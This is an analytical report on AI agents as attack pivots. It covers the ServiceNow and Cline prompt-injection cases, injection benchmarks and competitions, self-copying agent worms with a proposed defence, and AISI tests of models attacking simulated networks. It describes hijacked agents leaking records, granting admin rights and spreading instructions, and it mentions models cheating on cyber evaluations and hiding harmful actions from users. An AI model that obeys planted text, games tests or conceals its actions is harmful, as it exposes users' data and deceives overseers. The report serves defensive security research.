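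Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of research for online business software, created a ServiceNow account that could submit tickets but couldn't read other people's. Costello used it to submit a ticket with planted instructions. When an administrator had an agent process the ticket, that agent enlisted a more powerful one, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket to a place Costello's account could read. In other tests, the agents emailed records out of the system and gave an attacker's account administrator rights. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during the tests.

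The attacker had a low-privilege account and never obtained the administrator's password. By default, Now Assist agents act with the privileges of whoever started the interaction, which in this case was the administrator. A graph of account permissions alone would therefore have shown a much smaller reach than Costello observed. A company would have to add the connections between agents to the graph, along with an arrow from everyone who can write a ticket to every agent that reads tickets.

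ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation. This makes the finding more credible, since the company had no reason to concede the point if it were false. Because the behavior is intended, firms can't wait for a software update to remove the risk. AppOmni recommends keeping agents with different duties in separate teams and having a person approve sensitive actions.

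Costello chose the agents and their settings, so the tests show that the route exists in that configuration, but not how many ServiceNow customers have a similar one or how often the planted text would work. AppOmni also sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of behaviour, so it benefits from publicity about the problem. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted by MIT, lists the finding as "risk research, not an incident report".

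### From a GitHub issue to an npm package

In the other case, from February 2026, somebody did use a working company's credentials without permission. Cline is an open-source coding assistant whose developers keep its code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an "issue" to report a problem. On 21 December 2025, the developers added an AI agent to sort new issues.

In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan first disclosed that instructions in an issue's title could hijack the sorting agent, and that an attacker could then reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Khan reported this privately on 1 January, tried several more times to contact the company, and went public on 9 February. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing the credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for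 npm, a public registry from which developers download software packages, and left the exposed one active.

On 17 February somebody used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. According to the security advisory, copied in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the only change made the package also install OpenClaw, the open-source agent from MITRE's threat study. Cline withdrew the version about eight hours later. The advisory rates the severity as low. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), also considered the impact low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the altered package did not start OpenClaw's background service.

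One compromised package can reach many machines. A report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* puts Cline's usual npm downloads at around 90,000 a week. At an even rate, that would be 90,000 × 8 ÷ 168, or about 4,300 downloads in eight hours. The number of affected machines could be quite different, since one machine can download a package repeatedly and automated systems download packages that nobody uses. Had the compromised package installed a harmful program instead of OpenClaw, each developer's machine could have become a new foothold.

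It is less certain that the attacker got the token by hijacking the agent. Khan saw signs of tampering in Cline's release process between 31 January and 3 February, and considered the agent the most obvious way in but not a proven one. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from 28 January whose title contained planted instructions. The issue predates Khan's disclosure by 12 days, but the attacker could have seen Khan testing the attack on a public copy of the project. Bargury links the issue to the altered package with high confidence. The AI Incident Database more cautiously describes an unknown actor who "reportedly exploited" the agent. A hijack is the best explanation of the available evidence, although the security advisory confirms only that somebody used a compromised token.

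It is also unclear whether to call this a criminal attack. Bargury found that the same account had tested another company's GitHub automation a day earlier, and thinks the evidence fits a security researcher's demonstration better than a malicious campaign. The harmless payload supports this view. Still, Cline had not authorised anyone to publish the package, and its users had not agreed to take part in a test. A catalogue that classified each case as either research or crime would leave out part of what happened.

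Here too, the time to detection depends on which event it is measured from. StepSecurity, which monitors npm, flagged the altered package 14 minutes after it was published, according to the report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. If the attack is counted from the issue that Bargury found, the alert came 20 days into it. Khan had publicly pointed out the signs of tampering on day 12, but the attacker was still able to publish the package.

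The sorting agent had limited permissions on GitHub, but its process shared stored build files with the release process, and those files provided a route to the publishing credentials. A firm that listed only what its agent's account could open would have missed this connection, much as the accounting firm's graph omitted the password in the technician's note.

In *AI agents as attack pivots*, the security consultant Christian Schneider (2026) treats such cases as a new class of lateral movement. In the older classes, an attacker moves through network connections or steals credentials and reuses them. Schneider argues that an attacker who hijacks an agent never touches the credentials and only influences the program that holds them. In his view, the defensive problem is different because no credential has been stolen, although the agent still uses an identity to log in, which is what identity-based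 movement has always meant.

That is a good reason for defenders to change how they look for an attack, and it fits the ServiceNow finding well. It matters less for calculating reach, which depends on the agent's permissions either way. In the Cline case, Schneider's main real-world example, a hijacked agent probably let the attacker in, but the attacker then stole a token and used it in the conventional way.

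### What a catalogue can show

One documented success is enough to show that a route exists. The ServiceNow finding is reason enough for a firm that runs several agents on one platform to check which agents can enlist which others, without waiting for statistics.

A catalogue can't show how often attacks succeed, because it doesn't record the total number of attempts. Almost all of the 36 cases in the promptware paper are attacks that worked. Nobody knows how many attempts failed, or how many agents read planted text and ignored it. The 11 cases with lateral movement therefore don't mean that a hijacked agent has a 31 per cent chance of spreading an attack.

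Selective publication can make a catalogue greatly overstate how often attacks spread. Suppose researchers hijack 100 agents, and the attack spreads from 5 of them. They publish all 5 of those cases because they are striking, but only 5 of the other 95. Half the entries in a catalogue of the published cases would then involve lateral movement, although the true share was 5 per cent. As simple hijacks become familiar, researchers also have more reason to publish attacks with additional stages, so the average number of stages in the catalogue can rise even if the products are no easier to attack.

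The count also depends on what a few people choose to study. Brodt and colleagues cite about a dozen works by one researcher, Johann Rehberger, so the count can rise because he published more that year, even if AI security didn't get worse. Researchers also tend to choose well-known products they can access. If a small supplier built the accounting firm's invoice agent, it may never appear in any catalogue, but that wouldn't mean it was safe.

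Criminal attacks, by contrast, are probably underreported. Criminals have no reason to publish their methods, and victims may not recognise a hijack when the logged activity comes from the agent's own account. The Cline attack became public partly because Khan had already described the weakness and because the altered package was in a public registry. A theft of files from a private company would leave much less for outsiders to find. The small number of confirmed criminal cases with lateral movement is therefore weak evidence that such cases are rare.

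Catalogues also differ in what they count as one case. The AI Incident Database groups similar incidents under the first one reported, so ten near-identical attacks could appear as a single entry. Brodt and colleagues list researchers' studies alongside incidents, while the AI Agent Index keeps the two separate. The strength of the evidence also varies within research. Schneider describes a working demonstration by the company Orca Security against a cloud security tool, and the company's hypothesis about an attack involving a customer service agent. Anyone adding up such entries needs to know whether an attacker carried out the attack, a researcher demonstrated it, or somebody only argued that it would work.

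## Experiments on hijacking agents and on spread between agents

An experiment can produce a success rate because it includes failed attempts, which the promptware catalogue leaves out. Researchers have measured the hijacking of single agents in great detail, and the largest competition described here had 1.8 million attempts. They have done far less work on how an attack spreads from one agent to the next.

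### The CAISI tests

CAISI published its hijacking tests in January 2025. It used AgentDojo, an open-source test environment from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging service Slack and a bank. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and while working on that task the agent comes across planted instructions for a harmful one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks.

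AgentDojo's harmful tasks left out several risks that CAISI considered a priority, so its staff added the phishing emails and the untrusted program described in the first section, and tasks that send large amounts of the user's data to a stranger. The program ran in an isolated Linux environment that stood in for the user's computer.

The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11 per cent of the time. The testers then worked with the UK's AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others, where the strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings. The 11 per cent figure showed only how well the model resisted attacks already in circulation, so a customer who relied on it would have badly underestimated the risk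 from an attacker willing to spend some time on this model.

Repeating each attack also raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57 per cent with a single attempt to 80 per cent with 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, 25 attempts would almost never all fail. Even a 10 per cent chance per attempt would give a 93 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁵). Some of the attacks must therefore have had almost no chance on any attempt, while others worked easily.

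The results for individual tasks support this. The agent often ran the malicious program but rarely completed a much longer task, which was to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. Crossing a network also takes many steps, so a high success rate on short tasks is a poor guide to how far planted text alone could direct an agent. But an attacker who gets the agent to run a malicious program doesn't need it to do anything else.

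### The Gray Swan competitions

The security company Gray Swan AI ran a public challenge from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by the UK institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, for prizes totalling $171,800. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), they made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 got an agent to break a policy. At least one attack succeeded against every model for every type of behaviour targeted. An automated judge scored the attempts, and experts from the UK and US government institutes could review appeals.

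Only part of this concerns hijacking, because in many attempts the participant was the agent's user and talked it into misbehaving. These direct attacks succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time. Indirect attacks, the kind the bookkeeper's invoice agent faces, planted instructions in data the agent read and succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time. For forbidden actions, as opposed to forbidden words, the rates were 4.2 per cent for direct attacks and 36.8 per cent for indirect ones.

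The overall success rate depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per user session. Dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4 per cent, but the paper's figure for all attacks, calculated per session, is 12.7 per cent. One session could presumably contain several attempts. Anyone comparing two competitions has to check whether the organisers counted attempts or sessions.

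Gray Swan later made the competition a recurring event. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a round in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a screen. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

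These rates understate how often the agents did something harmful, because in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent also hid the action from the user in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and met the other criteria in about 53 per cent of those, which gives the published 8.5 per cent. The stricter count suits a study of attacks that users would miss, but 16 per cent is the better measure of how often an attacker gets a foothold.

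Participants made around 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5. Only one in 200 worked, but participants as a group succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that the organisers scored.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn, because participants could read the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they needed the agent to take. A stranger sending invoices to the accounting firm would know much less. But the stranger could send a second invoice adapted to the agent's reply to the first, which the competition did not allow.

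### Rates for models in 2026

The 2025 results no longer describe the best models. Gray Swan turned its first challenge into a benchmark, a fixed set of attacks for testing later models. In 2025, a single attempt with these attacks succeeded for between 20 and 60 per cent of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts succeeded for nearly all of them on most models. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of results from Anthropic, reports a single-attempt success rate in 19 of its scenarios of about 18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.1 per cent for the later Claude Mythos Preview. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks reused from Gray Swan's arena succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

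The most detailed recent figures are for agents that use a web browser. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes 110 scenarios containing attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts at each.

| Model | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Scenarios broken, safeguards off | Scenarios broken, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
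| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 1 of 110 |

The safeguards are detectors for planted instructions and an automatic check on the agent's actions. Anthropic's product always runs the detectors, so the columns with safeguards off describe the models alone rather than the product customers would use. Zero successes in 110 scenarios is a strong result, but it is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7 per cent for scenarios of the same kind.

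The successes were concentrated, as in the CAISI tests. If each attempt on Fable 5.1 had an independent 2.64 per cent chance of success, ten attempts per scenario would have succeeded at least once in about 26 scenarios. They succeeded in only 10, nearly three times in each on average. A firm whose agent works in one of the vulnerable situations therefore faces a much higher risk than the overall rate, and most firms face a lower one.

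Of the 29 successful attacks, 20 ran on Claude Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5.1. When a request triggers Fable 5.1's filters for dangerous cyber or biology content, an older model answers instead. Sessions switched to Opus 4.8 in 11 per cent of attempts. Roughly 17 per cent of the attempts that switched succeeded, compared with less than 1 per cent of those that Fable 5.1 handled alone. The two groups contained different attacks, so these rates don't cleanly compare the models. Still, a customer can't assume that the newest model will be the one reading a hostile web page.

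The larger weakness is that the testers reused attacks they had developed against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. The CAISI tests showed that attacks can succeed much more often when attackers tailor them to the target model. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with a model it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Results for other developers are patchier. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figure for that model, which implies that just under 3 per cent of indirect attacks worked. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) gives a success rate of 1.5 per cent over 9,487 runs for attacks on Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights. In the same study's banking tasks, rates ranged from 0.1 to 42.9 per cent across eight models. The choice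 of model can therefore matter a great deal, and a small supplier that builds its invoice agent on a cheap model may be selling an agent that is far easier to hijack than the headline figures suggest.

*INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark covering several model families, shows that the measured success rate also depends on the scoring method. A language-model judge counted 19.6 per cent of the attacks as successful, while a rule-based check of the same runs counted 15.4 per cent. No model explicitly refused in more than 1 per cent of runs. An agent that resists planted text usually carries on with its work, so the firm may never learn of the attempted attack.

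These percentages cannot be ranked against each other because the attacks, tasks and definitions of success differ. Together, they support the conclusion that known attacks now rarely work against the best-defended models. It is much less certain how well those models resist new attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* suggests that leading models may remain vulnerable to more sophisticated attacks that adapt to the target. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, reports successful attacks on models from every leading provider, but PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in that result.

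Repeated attempts still help an attacker in some settings. Anthropic's system card of February 2026, as reported by VentureBeat, shows that 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface with safeguards off, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1 per cent.

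### One attack, thousands of times

A test with thousands of successful attacks may contain only a few different ones. Developers commonly run an automated attack program against a model, keep every attack that works, and train the model to resist them. One would expect the program that finds more attacks to produce the stronger defence. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when developers treat the number of attacks as a sign of the collection's quality.

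The researchers ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith found 7,132 successful attacks on 69 per cent of the tasks, and RL-Hammer found 4,282 on 33 per cent. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set of attacks, then tested both copies with three kinds of attack absent from both sets. They repeated this with a second small model and a second training method. The table gives the number of test tasks, out of 40, in which the most effective new attack succeeded.

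| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for good runs | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-8B, rewarded for good runs | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, copying good runs | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying good runs | 6 | 5 |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four cases, but in two of those the difference was only one or two tasks. Even the gap between 11 and 19 could arise by chance about one time in ten, if the two results are treated as independent samples. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected model, so the results cover only known weak spots. The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence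 that it makes the defence worse.

He and colleagues found more direct evidence of repetition. They had a language model describe the technique behind each successful attack and turned the descriptions into a list of recurring techniques. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from a separate source. If an attack program kept finding new techniques, the score should have kept rising. With RL-Hammer it levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B, and with PISmith it stalled or fell soon after the start. Both programs include checks meant to encourage variety, but these measure wording, so a program can satisfy them by rephrasing an attack that already works.

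The team's own program earns an extra reward for techniques it has not used before, and scored about 0.60 and 0.77. Its lead is unsurprising, since the researchers built it around this score. The resulting defence is a fairer test. After three models were trained on the more varied collection with an improved training method, attackers who could revise their text about 250 times per task succeeded against them on between 0 and 10 per cent of the 40 tasks.

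Repeating the same trick in a test set distorts the success rate. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 attacks that all work on the invoice agent. Of these, 900 are rewordings of one trick, and the other 100 use ten different tricks. If the supplier trains the agent to resist the common trick and runs the test again, the success rate falls from 100 to 10 per cent, although ten of the eleven tricks still work. An attacker who tries each trick once will still get in. Repetition can also make an agent look much more vulnerable than it is, if most of the test set consists of rewordings of one trick that works and the agent resists most others.

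It also makes results look more precise than they are. For tool-using agents, Dziemian and colleagues give a success rate of 4.82 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.68 to 4.96. An interval that narrow makes sense if the attempts are independent, but the organisers removed only exact duplicates. They found one group of 63 nearly identical successful attacks from a single participant, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A different set of participants could easily have produced a rate well outside the interval.

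Other work has found the same pattern. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes 1,433 winning attacks from a competition the company ran with the University of California, Berkeley. Many used the same tactic in different settings, such as faking approval for an expense claim or an inflated industrial order. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that most automated attack programs aim for a high success rate and don't measure variety. It instead works through a fixed list of techniques and reports how many it covered. That number should accompany every success rate, because it helps readers distinguish an agent that resists many kinds of attack from one that resists only one.

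### Where the scoring stops

Most of these experiments end after scoring a single forbidden action, so they don't measure how far a hijacked agent could spread. AgentDojo checks whether the agent completed the planted task. In the later Gray Swan competition, the agent had one turn to carry out one target action. Anthropic's browser test ends when a program checks whether the planted instruction worked.

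At the accounting firm, such a test would record a success when the invoice agent ran a stranger's program, and it would end before the program tried to reach the shared drive. If a second firm used the same agent but gave it access only to a folder of invoices, the test would produce the same success rate there, even though an intruder could reach the backup server at the first firm and almost nothing at the second.

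A single success rate can also combine actions of very different importance, because it counts every success equally. One scenario in the later competition had the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read, which could make a user lose the contract. In another, a coding agent could insert a backdoor into the software it was working on, which might give an attacker access to every machine that runs the software.

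The choice of forbidden actions may also make agents look safer than they would be during a real intrusion. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* points out that a model can fall for planted instructions and still avoid harm because it recognises the requested action as dangerous. A test that asks only for harmful actions can't distinguish this kind of refusal from the ability to ignore planted text. Many steps in lateral movement look harmless on their own, so an agent that would never send a ransom demand might still follow planted instructions to list the files on a shared drive or open a technician's note.

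Most tests also place the attack in text that the model reads, although the software around the model can be vulnerable too. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm Manifold Security found a way for other browser extensions to trigger Claude for Chrome's built-in tasks, including reading the user's email. Claude for Chrome did not check whether a click came from the user, so even a model that resisted every planted instruction would have been exposed. One response is to test complete products. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a three-week Gray Swan contest that targeted agents as companies deploy them.

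Researchers have to let a run continue past the forbidden action to learn how far an attacker gets. Exercises on simulated networks do this, usually with a model openly instructed to attack. A few experiments have instead tracked planted instructions from one agent to the next.

### Self-spreading instructions

The idea comes from Morris II, the 2024 experiment with email assistants in *Here Comes the AI Worm*. The experiment used text that copied itself, and it was named after the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet in 1988.

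Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested a worm that could outlast a single conversation. They studied three open-source agent frameworks, which they left unnamed while the maintainers worked on fixes. The agents run for long periods, keep notes and task lists in files, wake up on a schedule to check for work, and exchange messages with people and other agents through services such as Slack and Telegram. The researchers ran all the experiments in closed test environments with their own accounts.

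Their definition of spread required an agent to read the planted text, save it or something with the same effect in its own files, load it again later, and send it to another agent, which then had to go through the same cycle. This is a much stricter test than whether an agent takes one forbidden action. It was met in all three frameworks without human involvement after the first message, and in each one the text passed through a chain of three agents. Another chain of three crossed from one framework to another, with no changes for the different software.

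The attacker also gained more access as the attack spread. An agent that could only handle files and messages passed the text to one that could run commands, and that second agent carried out the attacker's instructions. This is lateral movement in the ordinary sense, since the attacker could then do things that the first agent could not. It resembles the ServiceNow finding, in which a weak account used an administrator's powers through a chain of agents.

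Zha and Wang also changed the agents' permissions in one framework and recorded whether the planted text survived in an agent's files and whether it spread.

| What the agent could do | Text survived | Text spread |
|---|---|---|
| Write files and send messages | Yes | Yes |
| Write files only | Yes | No |
| Send messages only | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

The paper's most useful result for the accounting firm is that taking away an agent's ability to send messages stopped the spread, whatever the agent had read. An agent that could send messages but not write files still passed the text on, so clearing its memory every night would not be enough. Removing both permissions stopped everything, but left the agent able to do little of its normal work.

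The study shows that this kind of spread is possible, but not how likely it is. The paper reports results mainly as successes for each framework, without the number of attempts. It reports 100 per cent compliance for both models it tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also without the number of runs. Zha and Wang conclude that the weakness lies mainly in how people build agents and not in any particular model. The permission results partly support this conclusion, since an agent that never loads or forwards outside text can't pass it on. But results from two older, smaller models are weak evidence that the choice of model matters little, especially when hijacking rates elsewhere range from under 1 to over 40 per cent.

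A worm's spread depends heavily on the success rate at each step. In the earlier example, each hijacked agent sent the text to ten others that read their mail, so an outbreak would grow only if more than one in ten of them followed it. At 100 per cent, each hijacked agent would hijack ten more. At the 2.64 per cent that Anthropic measured for Fable 5.1 with safeguards off, it would hijack about 0.26, and the outbreak would soon die out. If every agent received the text ten times, a better guide would be the share of scenarios broken within ten attempts, about 9 per cent. Each hijacked agent would then hijack about 0.9 others, just too few to sustain the outbreak. These estimates are crude because the rates come from a browser test, and text that has to copy itself faces extra obstacles. Agents often summarise what they read before passing it on, and the summary can omit the instruction. Zha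 and Wang found a way to make their text more likely to survive summarising, but they published no figures for the improvement.

The speed of spread is uncertain too. Zha and Wang argue that if agents wake up often, an attack could compromise every agent within reach in minutes, but their efficiency results give the length of each chain and not how long the spread took. A chain of three also can't show what would happen among hundreds of agents, where many would receive the same text repeatedly and some would never receive it.

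### A defence that tracks what an agent has read

Zha and Wang propose a defence against planted text that spreads through files. An agent writes the text to a file, later loads that file, and then takes a risky action. Ordinary permissions don't catch this sequence because each step can be legitimate by itself. The defence aims to prevent the full sequence for any file, however much time passes between steps.

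It does so mainly with two rules. If untrusted text may have entered a file, the system stops the agent from loading that file while the agent can take risky actions. After an agent reads untrusted text from outside, such as a message from a stranger, the system blocks risky actions until something other than the model has cleared it. The system also locks the agent's main configuration files and keeps free-form summaries out of its trusted memory.

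Zha and Wang prove that under these rules the sequence can't be completed, however many agents are involved. If the text comes back through a file, the first rule blocks the loading step, and if it arrives directly from outside, the second rule blocks the risky action. The proof depends on the system checking every load and treating everything an agent writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted. The guarantee fails if the system overlooks even one route, such as a stored file that two programs share, as in the Cline case.

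In tests on one of the three frameworks, the defence stopped every attack chain the researchers had demonstrated. They say it did so without disrupting legitimate work, but they don't report how many tasks the agents completed and have put off publishing how much the defence slows them down.

That claim is hard to accept for an agent like the bookkeeper's, because their definition of a risky action includes sending email and changing shared files. The agent reads messages from strangers all day, so the first invoice each morning would block it from replying to a supplier or filing a document until something cleared it. The firm might avoid this by having a simple program extract the amount and account number from each invoice, so that the agent never reads the supplier's text. An attacker could still supply a false account number, but that would be ordinary invoice fraud and would not spread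 to anyone else's agent.

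## Attack exercises on simulated networks

The best-documented attack exercises on cyber ranges come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Testers openly tell a model to attack, as they do in the other studies described here. AISI also switched off the developers' filters for hacking requests, which was standard in its cyber tests, including the one that led to its July 2026 incident. The scores therefore measure capability, not how a hijacked agent would behave.

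### The Last Ones

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI planted a 32-step route through it, from a first look around to full takeover. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the objective is to extract sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do this, the model has to find and exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and work out what unfamiliar software does.

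The model starts with access to the network and instructions to attack it. It also gets the tools in Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testers, and some more specialised tools. A simple program runs the commands the model writes and returns the output, and the model then decides what to try next, without human help. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A long run produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the program condenses the earlier parts as it goes.

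The 32 steps fall into nine milestones, and a run's score rises as the model passes them. AISI publishes the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that completed all 32. Testers have to check how a model completed the steps before they can trust the count, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete the range. An earlier AISI estimate of 14 hours is still in circulation, but the 20-hour figure is better to quote because it is newer and AISI published it alongside the first finished runs. Neither estimate affects the step counts.

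### Results from April and May 2026

AISI gave Claude Opus 4.6 ten attempts at The Last Ones, and the model averaged 16 steps without ever finishing. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in three of its ten runs. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at the end of April and that it finished two of ten runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave higher figures for both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

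| Reported | Model | Average steps, of 32 | The Last Ones finished | Cooling Tower finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | No |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 | No |
| April | GPT-5.5 | Not given here | 2 of 10 | No |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given here | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Not given here | 3 of 10 | Not given here |

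"Cooling Tower", AISI's second range, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come first. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 failed in the same part of the range. When steps come in a fixed order, a model that fails an early one can't attempt the rest, so a low score may not reflect its ability on the later steps.

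The version of Mythos Preview that finished Cooling Tower in May was a newer checkpoint, a later saved state of the same model. AISI points out that capability can jump this way without a new release. A test report that identifies a model only by name may therefore be out of date even if the name hasn't changed.

From the April results, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. The range had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model.

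### What ten runs can show

Mythos Preview finished three of its ten runs, a rate of 30 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 7 to 65 per cent. If its true rate were 7 per cent, it would finish three or more runs in only about one in 40 such ten-run tests. If its true rate were 65 per cent, it would finish three or fewer about as rarely.

An attacker who made five independent attempts would get at least one full takeover about 30 per cent of the time if the true success rate were at the low end of that interval, and more than 99 per cent of the time if it were at the high end. To measure a per-attempt success rate near 30 per cent to within five percentage points either way, AISI would need about 320 runs, which could use up to 32 billion tokens.

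Comparisons between models are even less certain. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished six runs and the older one finished three. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 37 per cent of the time. Opus 4.6 finished none, but even the gap between it and the older Mythos Preview would arise by chance about one time in five. GPT-5.5's change from two to three could easily be due to chance.

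Besides the finished runs, there are two other pieces of evidence that Mythos Preview really is better than Opus 4.6. It averaged more steps, and its newer version finished a second range that no model had finished before.

The interval covers only repeats of the same attack on the same network. It leaves out variation between companies' networks, which could easily be larger. In May AISI had two ranges, and two networks designed by the testers are not enough to estimate how often a model would succeed against companies in general.

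### Average steps and finished runs

Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps in its ten runs in April. The three runs it finished account for 96 of them, so the other seven averaged about 18. Opus 4.6, the older model, averaged 16. Most of Mythos Preview's lead therefore came from the three finished runs.

The two measures can even rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model always stops after step 24 because it lacks a skill that step 25 requires. A second model has every skill but makes careless mistakes, so it completes all 32 steps in three runs out of ten and stops after step 10 in the others. The first model has the higher average, at 24 steps compared with (3 × 32 + 7 × 10) ÷ 10 = 16.6, but only the second ever takes over the whole network. If the attack reaches the payroll data at step 20, though, the first model is more dangerous because it gets that far in every run.

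Small gains in reliability can also greatly increase the number of finished runs. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to pass each step 96.3 per cent of the time to finish three runs in ten, and 98.4 per cent of the time to finish six in ten. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps differ and a model can retry one that fails, but they show how a modest improvement in a model could double how often it takes over a network.

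AISI's other tests show how much harder a chain of steps is than separate tasks. These tests are self-contained problems, each on a skill such as web exploitation, and AISI estimates that six of them would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth every time when AISI removed the limit. With up to 100 million tokens, it finished The Last Ones in only three of ten runs. The range is longer, at an estimated 20 hours, but it also requires a model to keep track of what it finds on one machine and use it on another.

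The scores also depend on the token budget. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps with a limit of 100 million tokens. It was still gaining steps when it reached the limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more. An attacker who paid for more tokens might therefore get further with the same model.

### Zero Energy

In April, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the newest results, from a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted attack route. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

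*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) says the network represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The network has separate account directories for its corporate, management and research parts, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and attack-detection software on its machines. The models began with access to the network but no account on it. AISI told the models only that their goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part.

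Without a planted route, the models had to do some research themselves. Zorz reports that they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges. On The Last Ones, a model could succeed by finding planted weaknesses. Zero Energy is better evidence about networks whose owners have tried to remove the weaknesses they know of.

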